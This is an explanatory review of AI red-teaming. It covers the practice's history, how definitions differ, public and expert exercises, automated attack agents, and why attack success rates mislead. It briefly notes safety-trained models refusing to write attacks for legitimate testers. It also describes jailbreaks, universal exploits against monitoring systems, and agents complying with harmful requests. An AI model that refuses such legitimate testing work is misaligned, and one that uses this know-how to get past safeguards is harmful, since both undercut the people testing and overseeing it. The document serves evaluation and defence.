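# Red-teaming in AI safety evaluation: what it shows, what it misses, and what other evidence is needed

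## What red-teaming is and what a claim of safety has to show

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves harmfully. The search can be done by people, software, or both together. Most red-teaming is done on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text and generate a reply to whatever a user types. A red team sends the model requests, rewords the ones that fail, and looks for replies that the developer meant to prevent, such as those that reveal someone's private data or help with a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, lists red-teaming among the common methods for assessing the risks of AI.

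### From war games to chatbots

The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The modern practice took shape during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union and the blue team represented the United States.

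Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s. The US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and report the weaknesses they found. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. After the attacks of September 2001, the scope widened from networks to buildings and staff, so a red team might test whether a door was secure or whether an employee would believe a stranger on the telephone.

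Researchers began red-teaming language models in 2022. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, discusses two papers from that year. In one, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful text and published 38,961 of the attacks. In the other, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write test prompts for another. In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then, in which attendees attacked several companies' models by typing prompts. Jessica Ji remarked in CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* (2023) that the focus on prompts abandons some of what the term had meant in cybersecurity, where attackers use any route that works. Both manual and automated methods are still in use. *The 2026 Singapore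 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose lead writers were Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, describes the best current red-teaming as a combination of the two.

### Definitions still differ

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by companies, and 104 research papers, and found no agreed definition of red-teaming. The exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what happened to the findings. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", but did not specify which flaws testers should look for, who should take part or how they should report. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming, as publicly defined, as a cure for every possible risk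 "verges on security theater".

Official bodies have not agreed on a definition since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two. Its glossary defines red-teaming as a systematic process in which dedicated people or teams search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Its table of risk-analysis methods defines it as an exercise in which people or automated systems pretend to be an adversary and attack an organisation's technology. A doctor who systematically looks for medical errors in a chatbot's replies would be red-teaming under the first definition but hardly under the second, since she isn't imitating an attacker. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as safety and security evaluation by a third party, and treats it as one branch of ordinary software testing. Read literally, that excludes a company's tests of its own model, which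 make up a large part of what companies call red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues argue for a still broader meaning, in which red-teaming is an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

So a company's statement that it red-teamed a model conveys little until the company adds who searched, for what, and for how long.

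### The basic terms in one example

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a general chatbot that has picked up some knowledge of law. People with no legal training ask it questions and act on its false advice, and a court fines them.

That description is a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, with what resources, by what steps and to what end. Nobody in this one intends harm, though many threat models include a malicious user. The threat model determines what the testers may try and what counts as a failure. For example, a confident paragraph on eviction law is a failure in a chatbot for the general public but may be what the buyers of a tool for solicitors want.

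A safeguard is anything that stops a system from giving harmful help. The developer of the legal chatbot could train it to decline legal questions and refer users to a reputable source, filter its replies, or ban accounts that abuse it.

One way to test the chatbot is with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that testers give to every system in the same way and score by a fixed rule. For example, they might ask 500 legal questions and mark the system down for each reply that contains advice instead of a referral. A red-team tester instead chooses each message based on the chatbot's last reply, rewording a refused request or returning to the subject later in the conversation. One complete attempt of this kind is called a campaign. Both methods need a judge, often another AI model, to decide whether a given reply was harmful. CSET looked at 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run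 tests directly. Over half of those 18 tools used AI judges, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the judgements were.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. If the chatbot fails a law exam, it may not know the law, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. They can give clearer instructions, allow several attempts, or connect the model to a database of statutes. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

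### Who tests, and what they test

Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of team in their case studies: hand-picked specialists, crowds from online work platforms or live events, and language models that attack other models. Specialists usually had more time, and sometimes had access to a version of the model without its safeguards. Crowdworkers had short sessions through a standard interface. The main limits on automated attackers were the number of prompts and the computing power.

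Public exercises have two rationales, breadth and competition. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, takes the main aim of the practice to be covering a system's entire "harm surface", meaning all the ways it could do harm. Many people with different backgrounds should together see more of that surface than a small team would. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes contests to invent new attacks on models and their defences. Chouldechova and colleagues observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that automation blurs the boundary between red-teaming and benchmarks. A program that sends the same fixed list of attacks to every system is in effect a benchmark.

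Testing what a model can do is different from testing whether its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes this distinction for biology. Many tests of biological ability take place after training but before the developer adds safeguards, and separate evaluations afterwards measure what dangerous knowledge still gets through. One result can't replace the other, because whether a chatbot answers legal questions, for example, doesn't show how much law it knows. It may answer every question and know no law, or it may refuse them all and know a great deal, which anyone who gets past the refusal can then use.

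There is a similar gap between a model and a product. The model is the trained program, while the product, or system, is one or more models plus an interface, filters, tools and anything else the developer has attached. A product may be safer than its model because a filter catches harmful replies, but it can also be less safe. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, AI agents, which take actions with software tools as well as producing text, often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying model does as a chatbot. Majumdar and colleagues criticize current practice for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system and the people around it. A finding therefore applies to the particular configuration tested, and the *Singapore Consensus* asks evaluators to record the version of the system, its environment, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success.

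### Five claims that people draw from safety tests

People who cite a safety test may be making any of these claims:

1. A failure exists.
2. The failure happens at a certain rate.
3. System A is safer than system B.
4. The system adds to what people could do anyway.
5. No serious failure remains.

Red-teaming provides direct evidence for only the first claim. It can contribute to the others, but each also needs information that a search for failures does not produce.

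One case is enough to show that a failure exists, provided that others can reproduce it and the judge was right to call it harmful. If the legal chatbot has told a tenant to ignore a court date, a thousand harmless conversations do not cancel the finding. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies the strength of this evidence. Let ε be the probability that a test procedure reports a harmful output from a system that cannot produce it. A reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the system can produce the output by 1/ε, which is 100 if the false-alarm rate is 1%. The formula assumes that the procedure would always find the flaw in a system that has it. If it would find the flaw only half the time, the factor drops to 50, which is still strong evidence.

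The more common problem with a claim of this kind is that people disagree about what is harmful. Feffer and colleagues sorted their 104 papers by the risks they studied. Of these, 69 dealt only with outputs whose definition or seriousness people may dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with outputs the survey treats as unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private information. Much of the literature therefore reports failures that some readers would not accept as failures, and more examples will not persuade them.

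Estimating a harm rate requires a fair sample from a known population of uses. If a red-teamer gets bad legal advice in 40 of 50 conversations that she chose because they looked likely to go wrong, the 80 per cent failure rate does not estimate how often ordinary users would get bad advice. Kaur sets three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from test results: enough trials to tell a real difference from chance, test inputs that represent those in real use, and results that hold beyond the particular items tested. Kaur also notes that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone, because it depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method. Records of actual use, or benchmarks built from realistic questions, are better suited to estimating a rate.

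To compare the safety of two systems, red-teamers must pursue the same goals with the same effort against both, the same judge must score the results, and the score must mean the same thing for each system. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that a set of attacks achieved, according to the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues ask under what conditions this rate measures a system's safety, and they quote Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests. Bengio and colleagues count red-teamers' ability to adapt to the system in front of them as a key advantage over benchmarks, but it also makes comparison harder, because testers who adapt give the two systems different tests. If attacks succeed 30 per cent of the time against system A and 10 per cent against system B, B may be safer, or its testers may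 have been less skilled.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other resources they would have had. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. Researchers give some participants the AI system and others, for instance, only an internet search engine, set both groups the same task, and measure the difference. A red-team exercise has no such group, and it generally stops too early. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have put the content to use. For example, one of the field's stock test questions is how to build a bomb. A reply proves that the safeguard is brittle, but not that it made anyone more dangerous, since related information is available on Wikipedia, as Feffer and colleagues remark.

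The claim that no serious failure remains is the one the public most wants and the hardest to support. People tend to base it on a test or campaign that found no harmful behaviour. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not imply low risk, because flaws often escape detection, especially when the red team has limited access or resources. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. To claim more than that, a developer would need an account of the ways the system could cause serious harm and, for each, a reason to think the tests would have caught it. Mathematical proof would be better still, but the *Singapore Consensus* reports that current methods cannot give strong assurances of that kind about the behaviour of the most advanced models.

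CSET compares a red team to burglars a bank hires to test its vault, and says that if the vault stays locked, the bank has evidence that its security works. But that evidence applies only to the kind of burglar the bank had in mind. A team's failure to pick the lock shows very little about whether a caller could persuade an employee to open the door.

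## Expert and public red-team exercises: what they find and what they leave out

The findings of a red-team exercise depend on choices its organisers make before and after testing. Two competent teams can choose differently and report different failures in the same system.

### The steps of an exercise

An exercise starts with a threat model. Among the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed in 2024, broad threat models, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones, such as risks to national security. Organisers hope that a broad threat model will produce a variety of attacks, but testers short of time tend to return to whichever harm was easiest to produce. A narrow one gives more depth on one subject and no information about the rest. The threat model also determines whom the exercise protects. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of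 red-teaming practice, includes this among its criteria for the work. For example, testers of a legal chatbot who want to protect the company from lawsuits will not look for the same replies as testers who want to protect tenants.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a more disciplined approach, in which the developer first writes a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The red team then identifies the assumptions the argument depends on, such as that a filter catches every request on a dangerous subject, and looks for counterexamples. If it finds one, the developer decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguard needs more work. This makes it clear how each finding affects the safety case, but any assumption that nobody noticed goes untested.

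CSET (2025), summarising a workshop on AI testing, reports that most exercises cover a single model in isolation because testers' time is limited, and that the results describe that model only at the time of testing. Whether testers measure a model's safeguards or its underlying abilities depends on their level of access. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI disabled the filters that normally block hazardous biological queries to GPT-5.6 Sol, then its newest flagship model. This let SecureBio's testers probe the model's biological abilities more deeply, but their results do not describe what the public would receive. CSET suggests testing versions with and without safeguards side by side to measure how much the safeguards achieve.

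The organisers then recruit a team and set its working conditions. Crowdworkers in the 2024 survey spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, and people at live events could do only one task. Two of the other exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release.

The number of failures an exercise reports also depends partly on who rates the conversations. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a company's model, each time trying to make it break one rule of a safety policy. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If they were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating. Agreement among the annotators was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what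 chance would produce. They disagreed, for example, about whether a short story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules. When the model behaved well at first but broke the rule later, some blamed the attacker for tricking it.

Reporting varies just as much. Reports on only half of the exercises in the 2024 survey included examples of the harmful behaviour found, and none gave a full account of the time and money spent. Companies have a good reason to withhold examples, since attackers could copy them. Publishing the hours and spending carries much less risk, and without those figures a reader can't tell how thoroughly testers searched before reporting that they found no problems.

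The last steps are repair and retest. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that organisations track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix causes no new problems. OpenAI describes a similar routine for GPT-5.6. When someone reports a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards), the company reproduces it, repairs the gap and tests again. A successful retest shows that the reported attack no longer works, but it is much weaker evidence that a new attack would fail. Old findings can also serve as a benchmark for comparing models. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from human red-teaming and from real use.

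### Four exercises

The 2023 DEF CON event was large, public and short. Weidinger and colleagues sorted a sample of 3,883 of its conversations by subject. The largest group, with 682 conversations, consisted mainly of questions about the models' training, followed by refusals. Another 494 concerned personal and financial data, including details of celebrities, and 476 concerned passwords and account security. The counts include both successful and failed attempts, so they show what testers focused on.

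OpenAI used a small group of experts to test ChatGPT agent in 2025. The company's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that can operate a web browser, run code and access a user's data in services such as Google Drive, so it can cause harm in more ways than a chatbot that only writes text. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that 16 security researchers with PhDs had 40 hours to test it and found seven universal exploits, meaning attacks that work across many requests. Seven exploits would suggest a much weaker product if the researchers shared the 40 hours than if each had 40 hours, for a total of 640.

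OpenAI continued the search after launch. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry challenge. A fixed target makes entries easy to judge, but a prompt that worked on nine of the ten questions would not meet it, even though OpenAI would presumably want to know about that prompt.

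The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had much closer access when it tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 between May and August 2025. According to a summary by LLMBase, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and a view of the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI says the institute gave it detailed reports of more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Some reports led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to more training for the classifiers that flag dangerous content. The institute also found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system through manual and automated attacks, and OpenAI used them to measure and improve that system. The account of the repairs is OpenAI's own, but it is unusually specific about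 what the findings changed.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three exercises from late 2024 in which Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation, tried public red-teaming with government partners. For the first, it worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and enrolled 457 people in an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers drew the team for the second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. At a security conference, two groups attacked office software from four developers, using six categories of risk, and also assessed whether the categories were useful to a red team. The third exercise, with a Singapore government agency, looked for cultural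 and linguistic bias across nine countries. The paper gives no failure counts for any of the three. The exercises show that public bodies can recruit and organise such teams, but not yet that these teams find more than a company's own staff would.

Testers who adapt as they go can find failures that nobody had listed. In all six exercises in the 2024 survey, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. In the *STAR* exercise, Weidinger and colleagues found no significant differences by race or gender alone in how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, but when they looked at combinations of the two, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men. A benchmark with separate questions on race and gender could have missed this.

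### How the team and its instructions change the findings

Testers choose widely different subjects from one exercise to another. Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of *STAR* and DEF CON with the attacks Anthropic published in 2022. Just over half of the Anthropic sample concerned crime, help with malicious acts, or explicit fiction. About 42 per cent of the *STAR* sample concerned racism and bias by race or gender, which its instructions asked for. Anthropic and DEF CON both gave fairly open instructions, yet their testers concentrated on different subjects. The exercises also used different models, people and dates, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

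A team's resources also affect what it finds. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with little time typically chose risks where attacks succeeded easily, which may have left more complex risks completely untested. Experts explored different risks in more detail. Prize money can also affect what testers look for. A public contest to attack AI agents, run by Gray Swan with UK AISI, attracted thousands of participants with a prize pool of $171,800, and 161 of them won prizes. Few companies could hire enough people to match the effort that contests of this size bring in, but Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewards for easily identifiable harms can draw testers to the same few weaknesses.

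*STAR* also tested more directly whether the testers' identity matters. Members of a demographic group carried out half of the attacks aimed at that group, and outsiders carried out the other half. The two sets of attackers were about equally successful, but annotators from the targeted group found a violation in 50 per cent of the hate-speech conversations, compared with 41 per cent for other annotators. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a gap small enough to be chance. The paper gives the combined rate for the other annotators as 30 per cent in the text and 39 per cent in the table, so the separate figures are safer to use.

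These results support diverse judges more strongly than diverse attackers. But the instructions told everyone which group to target, so the results can't show whether a tester's background affects which subjects they think to test, which is one of the main ways it could matter. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues for involving the people whom stereotypes harm for this reason: a team's make-up determines which risks it prioritizes.

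Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested the effect of instructions while holding the attacker and its method constant. They took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them to name different harms at different levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. An AI attacker then used every version against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the results:

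- Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not.
- Instructions that defined the harm led to fewer successes than those that did not, 15.1 against 18.7 per cent.
- Medium-length instructions had a success rate of 14.9 per cent, compared with 18.0 for short ones and 19.2 for long ones.

The type of harm in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the target model. Changing the harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the model shifted them by about 1.31. On one heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3 per cent when they named one specific lethal harm. A company that tested only for the named harm might conclude that its model was well protected against all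 physical harm. But the broad attacks may have produced less serious material, since the success rate combines harms of different severity.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues caution that the examples and definitions were part of the original instructions, so some other feature of those texts may explain the differences. They add that the attackers were software, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. Still, the results give readers a reason to ask for a red team's instructions along with its success rate.

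There is less evidence about the number of rounds. Some organisations in the 2024 survey ran a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next, but these exercises also differed in many other ways. OpenAI built special configurations in response to UK AISI's results so that the institute could test more effectively. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) point out in *Security practices in AI development* that repeating an exercise doesn't necessarily widen the search if the organisers keep assembling the team in the same way.

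The effect of access is also hard to separate from the effect of skill. According to LLMBase, UK AISI's close access helped it find problems more effectively than external testing alone would have. That is plausible, because testers who can see a monitoring system have a better idea of where it might fail. But measuring the effect would require giving two similar teams different access to the same product.

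### What exercises leave out

Red-teamers try to make a system fail, while most users want its help. Weidinger and colleagues compared the three red-team samples with 3,165 real conversations in which users had flagged unwanted behaviour by the system. Two groups, one about advice and recommendations and the other about images and software, made up 44 per cent of the flagged conversations but less than 1 per cent of the 11,626 red-team conversations. The gap partly reflects how the conversations were collected. *STAR* did not let testers upload documents, for example, and users may flag a reply because it is useless rather than dangerous. But the comparison suggests that red teams rarely try the kind of conversation in which an ordinary person gets bad advice from a chatbot.

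Other harms build up too slowly for an exercise to catch. Conversations in *STAR* averaged about 16 turns, and many crowdworkers' tasks last less than an hour. If someone gradually comes to rely on a chatbot for every medical decision, each reply might look acceptable to a judge, and the harm might appear only after months. Majumdar and colleagues propose that red teams ask how users could become over-reliant while the system is still being designed. This is useful, but it depends on foresight and discussion because there are no replies to inspect yet.

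Effects on groups and institutions can also be hard to see in a single conversation. Feffer and colleagues give the example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations depend on the same model and repeat its mistakes. If every large employer in a city screened job applications with one model, an applicant it wrongly rejected might be turned away by all of them. CSET notes that in cybersecurity, how much a language model helps an attacker depends partly on the network under attack, which a test of the model alone does not include.

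A team also leaves out whatever it lacks the knowledge, language skills or time to try. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing is in English, and that many company red-teamers have limited knowledge of linguistics, history, law or ethics. *STAR* was English-only, and its organisers could not recruit as many people as they wanted from some demographic groups. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that red-teaming in industry competes for time and attention within product release cycles, so testers may have to stop for a launch while they still have ideas to try.

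### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues applied the term to red-teaming as a cure-all, partly because of what happened after the exercises they surveyed. All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, yet none led to a decision to withhold the model. Developers proposed fixes but often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. They also write that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while an outside team may be willing to recommend it but lack the power to enforce it.

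Spelda and Stritecky go further and argue that red-teaming cannot find all the gaps it is supposed to find. Developers train models to follow human preferences, but the training examples are incomplete and the model may generalise from them wrongly. Their reason for thinking red-teaming will miss some of these gaps is familiar from software testing, where even a simple program can have more possible sequences of operations than anyone could check. To infer overall reliability from a limited set of tests, engineers must make assumptions about how errors are distributed that they cannot verify by running every case.

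They argue that people accept safety claims the methods cannot guarantee because the routine of training, red-teaming and announcing the results has changed the public image of AI safety. This routine, they say, lets companies present commercial development as responsible, and it has influenced policy. They cite the 2023 US executive order, which the government rescinded in January 2025, as a case where the state accepted the practice as sufficient.

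Defenders can reply that an incomplete search still finds faults that developers can repair. For example, the UK AISI's reports led to changes in the product, its enforcement and its classifiers. Feffer and colleagues accept much of this. They consider existing evaluations necessary, though perhaps insufficient, and want red-teaming to continue alongside other methods. The comparison with software also proves less than it may seem to. Nobody has tested every path through a bank's computer systems, but people still rely on banks, partly because there is other evidence of how those systems perform. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to want additional evidence, but it does not mean the tests are only for show.

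The criticism that red-teaming is theatre is much stronger when nobody acts on the findings. In the research that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, most vulnerabilities reported by outside researchers persisted. One exception was an attack that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed, but only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after telling the company. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming merely performative when there is no process for tracking and verifying repairs. Whether that process exists is a more useful test than whether the search was complete, and an outsider can apply it by asking which faults the company fixed and who checked the fixes.

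Companies can also avoid theatre by making narrower claims about what their tests show. In a September 2026 revision, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". A press release that says only that experts red-teamed the model lets readers assume that the testing established much more.

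### Testing the whole product

Several critics want red teams to concentrate on complete products and realistic attackers. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that testing against clear product safety specifications should take priority over testing for abstract social biases or ethical principles. A specification states what the product must and must not do. For the legal chatbot, it might require a referral to a solicitor whenever a user mentions a court date. A judge can check whether a reply follows that rule far more easily than whether it was "harmful", and a failure gives the developer a specific fault to fix.

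Testing the product also covers its other safeguards. Wang and colleagues note that a deployed system can detect and ban malicious users, which a model alone cannot do. A jailbreak that works in a laboratory may therefore be of little use to someone whose account the company closes after three attempts. Connections between a model and other software can also create weaknesses that tests of the model alone will not show. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or search engine.

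*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticizes AI red teams for overlooking easier routes to the same harm and for inventing attackers without checking what real ones do. It recommends frequently updated profiles of likely attackers, based on current threat intelligence and the system's own records. For instance, if fraudsters can take over customers' accounts by guessing passwords, a company may learn little about its most urgent problem from a month of testing elaborate prompts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of work at Microsoft, similarly describes red-teaming as emulating real attacks on whole systems.

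Whole products are harder to test because they have more parts and therefore more combinations. One way to reduce the work is to restrict the product. CSET suggests defining what a model may do instead of listing everything it may not. Spelda and Stritecky favour small models for specific tasks, such as one that LinkedIn developed to match candidates with jobs. They argue that a narrow set of tasks is easier to specify and test, and that developers can more easily involve the people the system affects. This helps only where a narrow product will do, and customers want general-purpose assistants largely because they can use them for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

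A specification also gives more power to whoever writes it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) stresses that red-teaming helps define harm as well as test for it, and one argument for public exercises is that company teams favour the developer's categories over those users might choose. A hiring tool could meet every requirement in its specification and still disadvantage a group that the specification does not mention. Product teams therefore also need some open-ended searching by people who did not write the specification, to find out what it should have included.

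## Automated attacks and what their success rates measure

In a typical automated attack, one language model writes a message meant to draw a harmful reply from the target, the system under test. A second model, the judge, scores the reply. If the score is low, the attacking model reads the reply, changes its approach and tries again, until it succeeds or reaches the limit on tries.

Automated attack methods differ mainly in how they choose the next message. Some rewrite a single request repeatedly. Others develop several versions at once and drop the weakest, or begin with harmless questions and escalate during the conversation. An attacker can use any of these with an ordinary user's access. Other methods use the target's internal values to calculate which added text makes a harmful reply more likely. These require a copy of a model, although the text they produce sometimes works on other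 models too.

A person who red-teams a chatbot by hand ends up with some troubling conversations and an opinion about how hard they were to get. Automated red-teaming software scores every attempt, so testers can calculate an attack success rate. How well that rate measures the system's safety depends on what the testers counted.

### An agent that ran 674 attacks

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, describe an AI agent that also sets up the attacks. An operator types a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs the attacks, scores the replies and writes up the findings. In their case study, the agent pursued 68 harmful goals against Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. The agent completed 674 attacks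 in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85 per cent.

Dheekonda and colleagues class 401 of the 674 attacks on Llama Scout (59.5 per cent) as full successes, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals, so the 85 per cent figure is not the share of attacks in which the model gave harmful help. They appear to get that figure by dividing 573 "findings" by 674. They don't explain why there are more findings than successes, but 421 findings are rated medium severity or above, which is exactly the total of full and partial successes. The other 152 are rated low severity, so they seem to be attacks that the study classes as refusals.

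The three attack methods have success rates of 100, 100 and 96 per cent. These cannot average to 85, so they must measure something else, perhaps the share of goals that each method achieved at least once. Each "attack" was a series of attempts. The agent made 7,727 attempts, or about 11 per attack and 114 per goal. The rate also gives every success the same weight. A job advertisement in gendered language and a complete ransomware program both received the maximum score of 1.0, although the advertisement ranked one level lower for severity.

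The same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, which includes an interview with Dheekonda, names the judge as Kimi 2.5 and explains the choice by noting that models with strong safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks on sensitive subjects, even for legitimate testers. An agent's coverage therefore depends partly on which attacks its model will write, and testing may be hardest to automate on the subjects that most worry a developer. Tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects were still in progress.

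Help Net Security points out that a result on a mid-size 2025 model is weak evidence about current frontier systems. The title's claim of "weeks to hours" also lacks a controlled comparison, because nobody gave the same job to expert human testers. Dheekonda said that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of attack. Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment would take days. The case study shows that one operator can collect hundreds of possible failures in an afternoon, including 232 that the software rated critical, but someone then has to read them and decide which are real. The software lets a person overrule the judge and recalculates the totals, but the case study gives no error rate for the judge.

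### When two rates measure different things

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to estimate its intended quantity accurately. They give the analogy of a medical trial, which could not show that a new drug is better by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

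Testers can say what an attack success rate estimates only if they specify the range of harmful goals, what counts as success, what the attacker knows and may do, and how several tries at the same goal combine into one result. The rate is normally the percentage of goals achieved, not the percentage of attacks that succeed, so testers can raise it by allowing more tries at each goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues of attacks on Llama 2, a Meta model that is now several generations old. Huang's team reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own method and 31 per cent for an established one. Their method collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and the attack counted as a success if the judge found that reply harmful. The established method got one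 reply per request. Neither figure is evidence about present systems, but the comparison would be flawed in the same way with any model.

Suppose a request draws a harmful reply 1 per cent of the time. The chance that 392 independent tries all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 392 times, which is about 0.02. The chance of at least one success is therefore 0.98. The same request to the same model scores 1 per cent if the testers count success on one try and 98 per cent if they count at least one success in 392. In general, a request with a chance p of success on each try succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The effect is large even for rare failures:

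| Chance of success on one try | At least once in 10 tries | At least once in 100 tries | At least once in 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The right count depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Someone running an open model on their own computer can try as many times as they like, so the chance of at least one success matters. If a company closes accounts after three suspicious requests, the chance of success within three tries is more relevant. Evaluators should choose the number of tries based on the threat model before testing starts, and use the same number when comparing systems or attack methods.

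Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Huang's test to see how much of the effect came from the settings and how much from the way successes were counted. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. The success rate on one try stayed near 20 per cent under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings made the replies more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which was enough to produce more successes over 49 tries. Huang's team had concluded that some settings made the models more vulnerable. The repeated test suggests that most of the apparent vulnerability came from combining random settings with many tries.

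This also casts doubt on some elaborate attacks. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a small version of Llama 2, up to 50 times each, and got at least one success for 83 per cent of them. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods on the same model with a similar number of tries. The best reached 88 per cent, plus or minus four points, and most stayed below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone presenting a new attack that gets 50 tries should first show that it beats sending the unaltered request 50 times.

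### Harmful requests that break no rule

Even if two rates estimate the same quantity, the test requests may be a poor sample of what the testers want to measure. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 kinds of banned use. Without any attack, the models complied with between 31 and 52 per cent of the requests overall, and with between 80 and 94 per cent in some categories.

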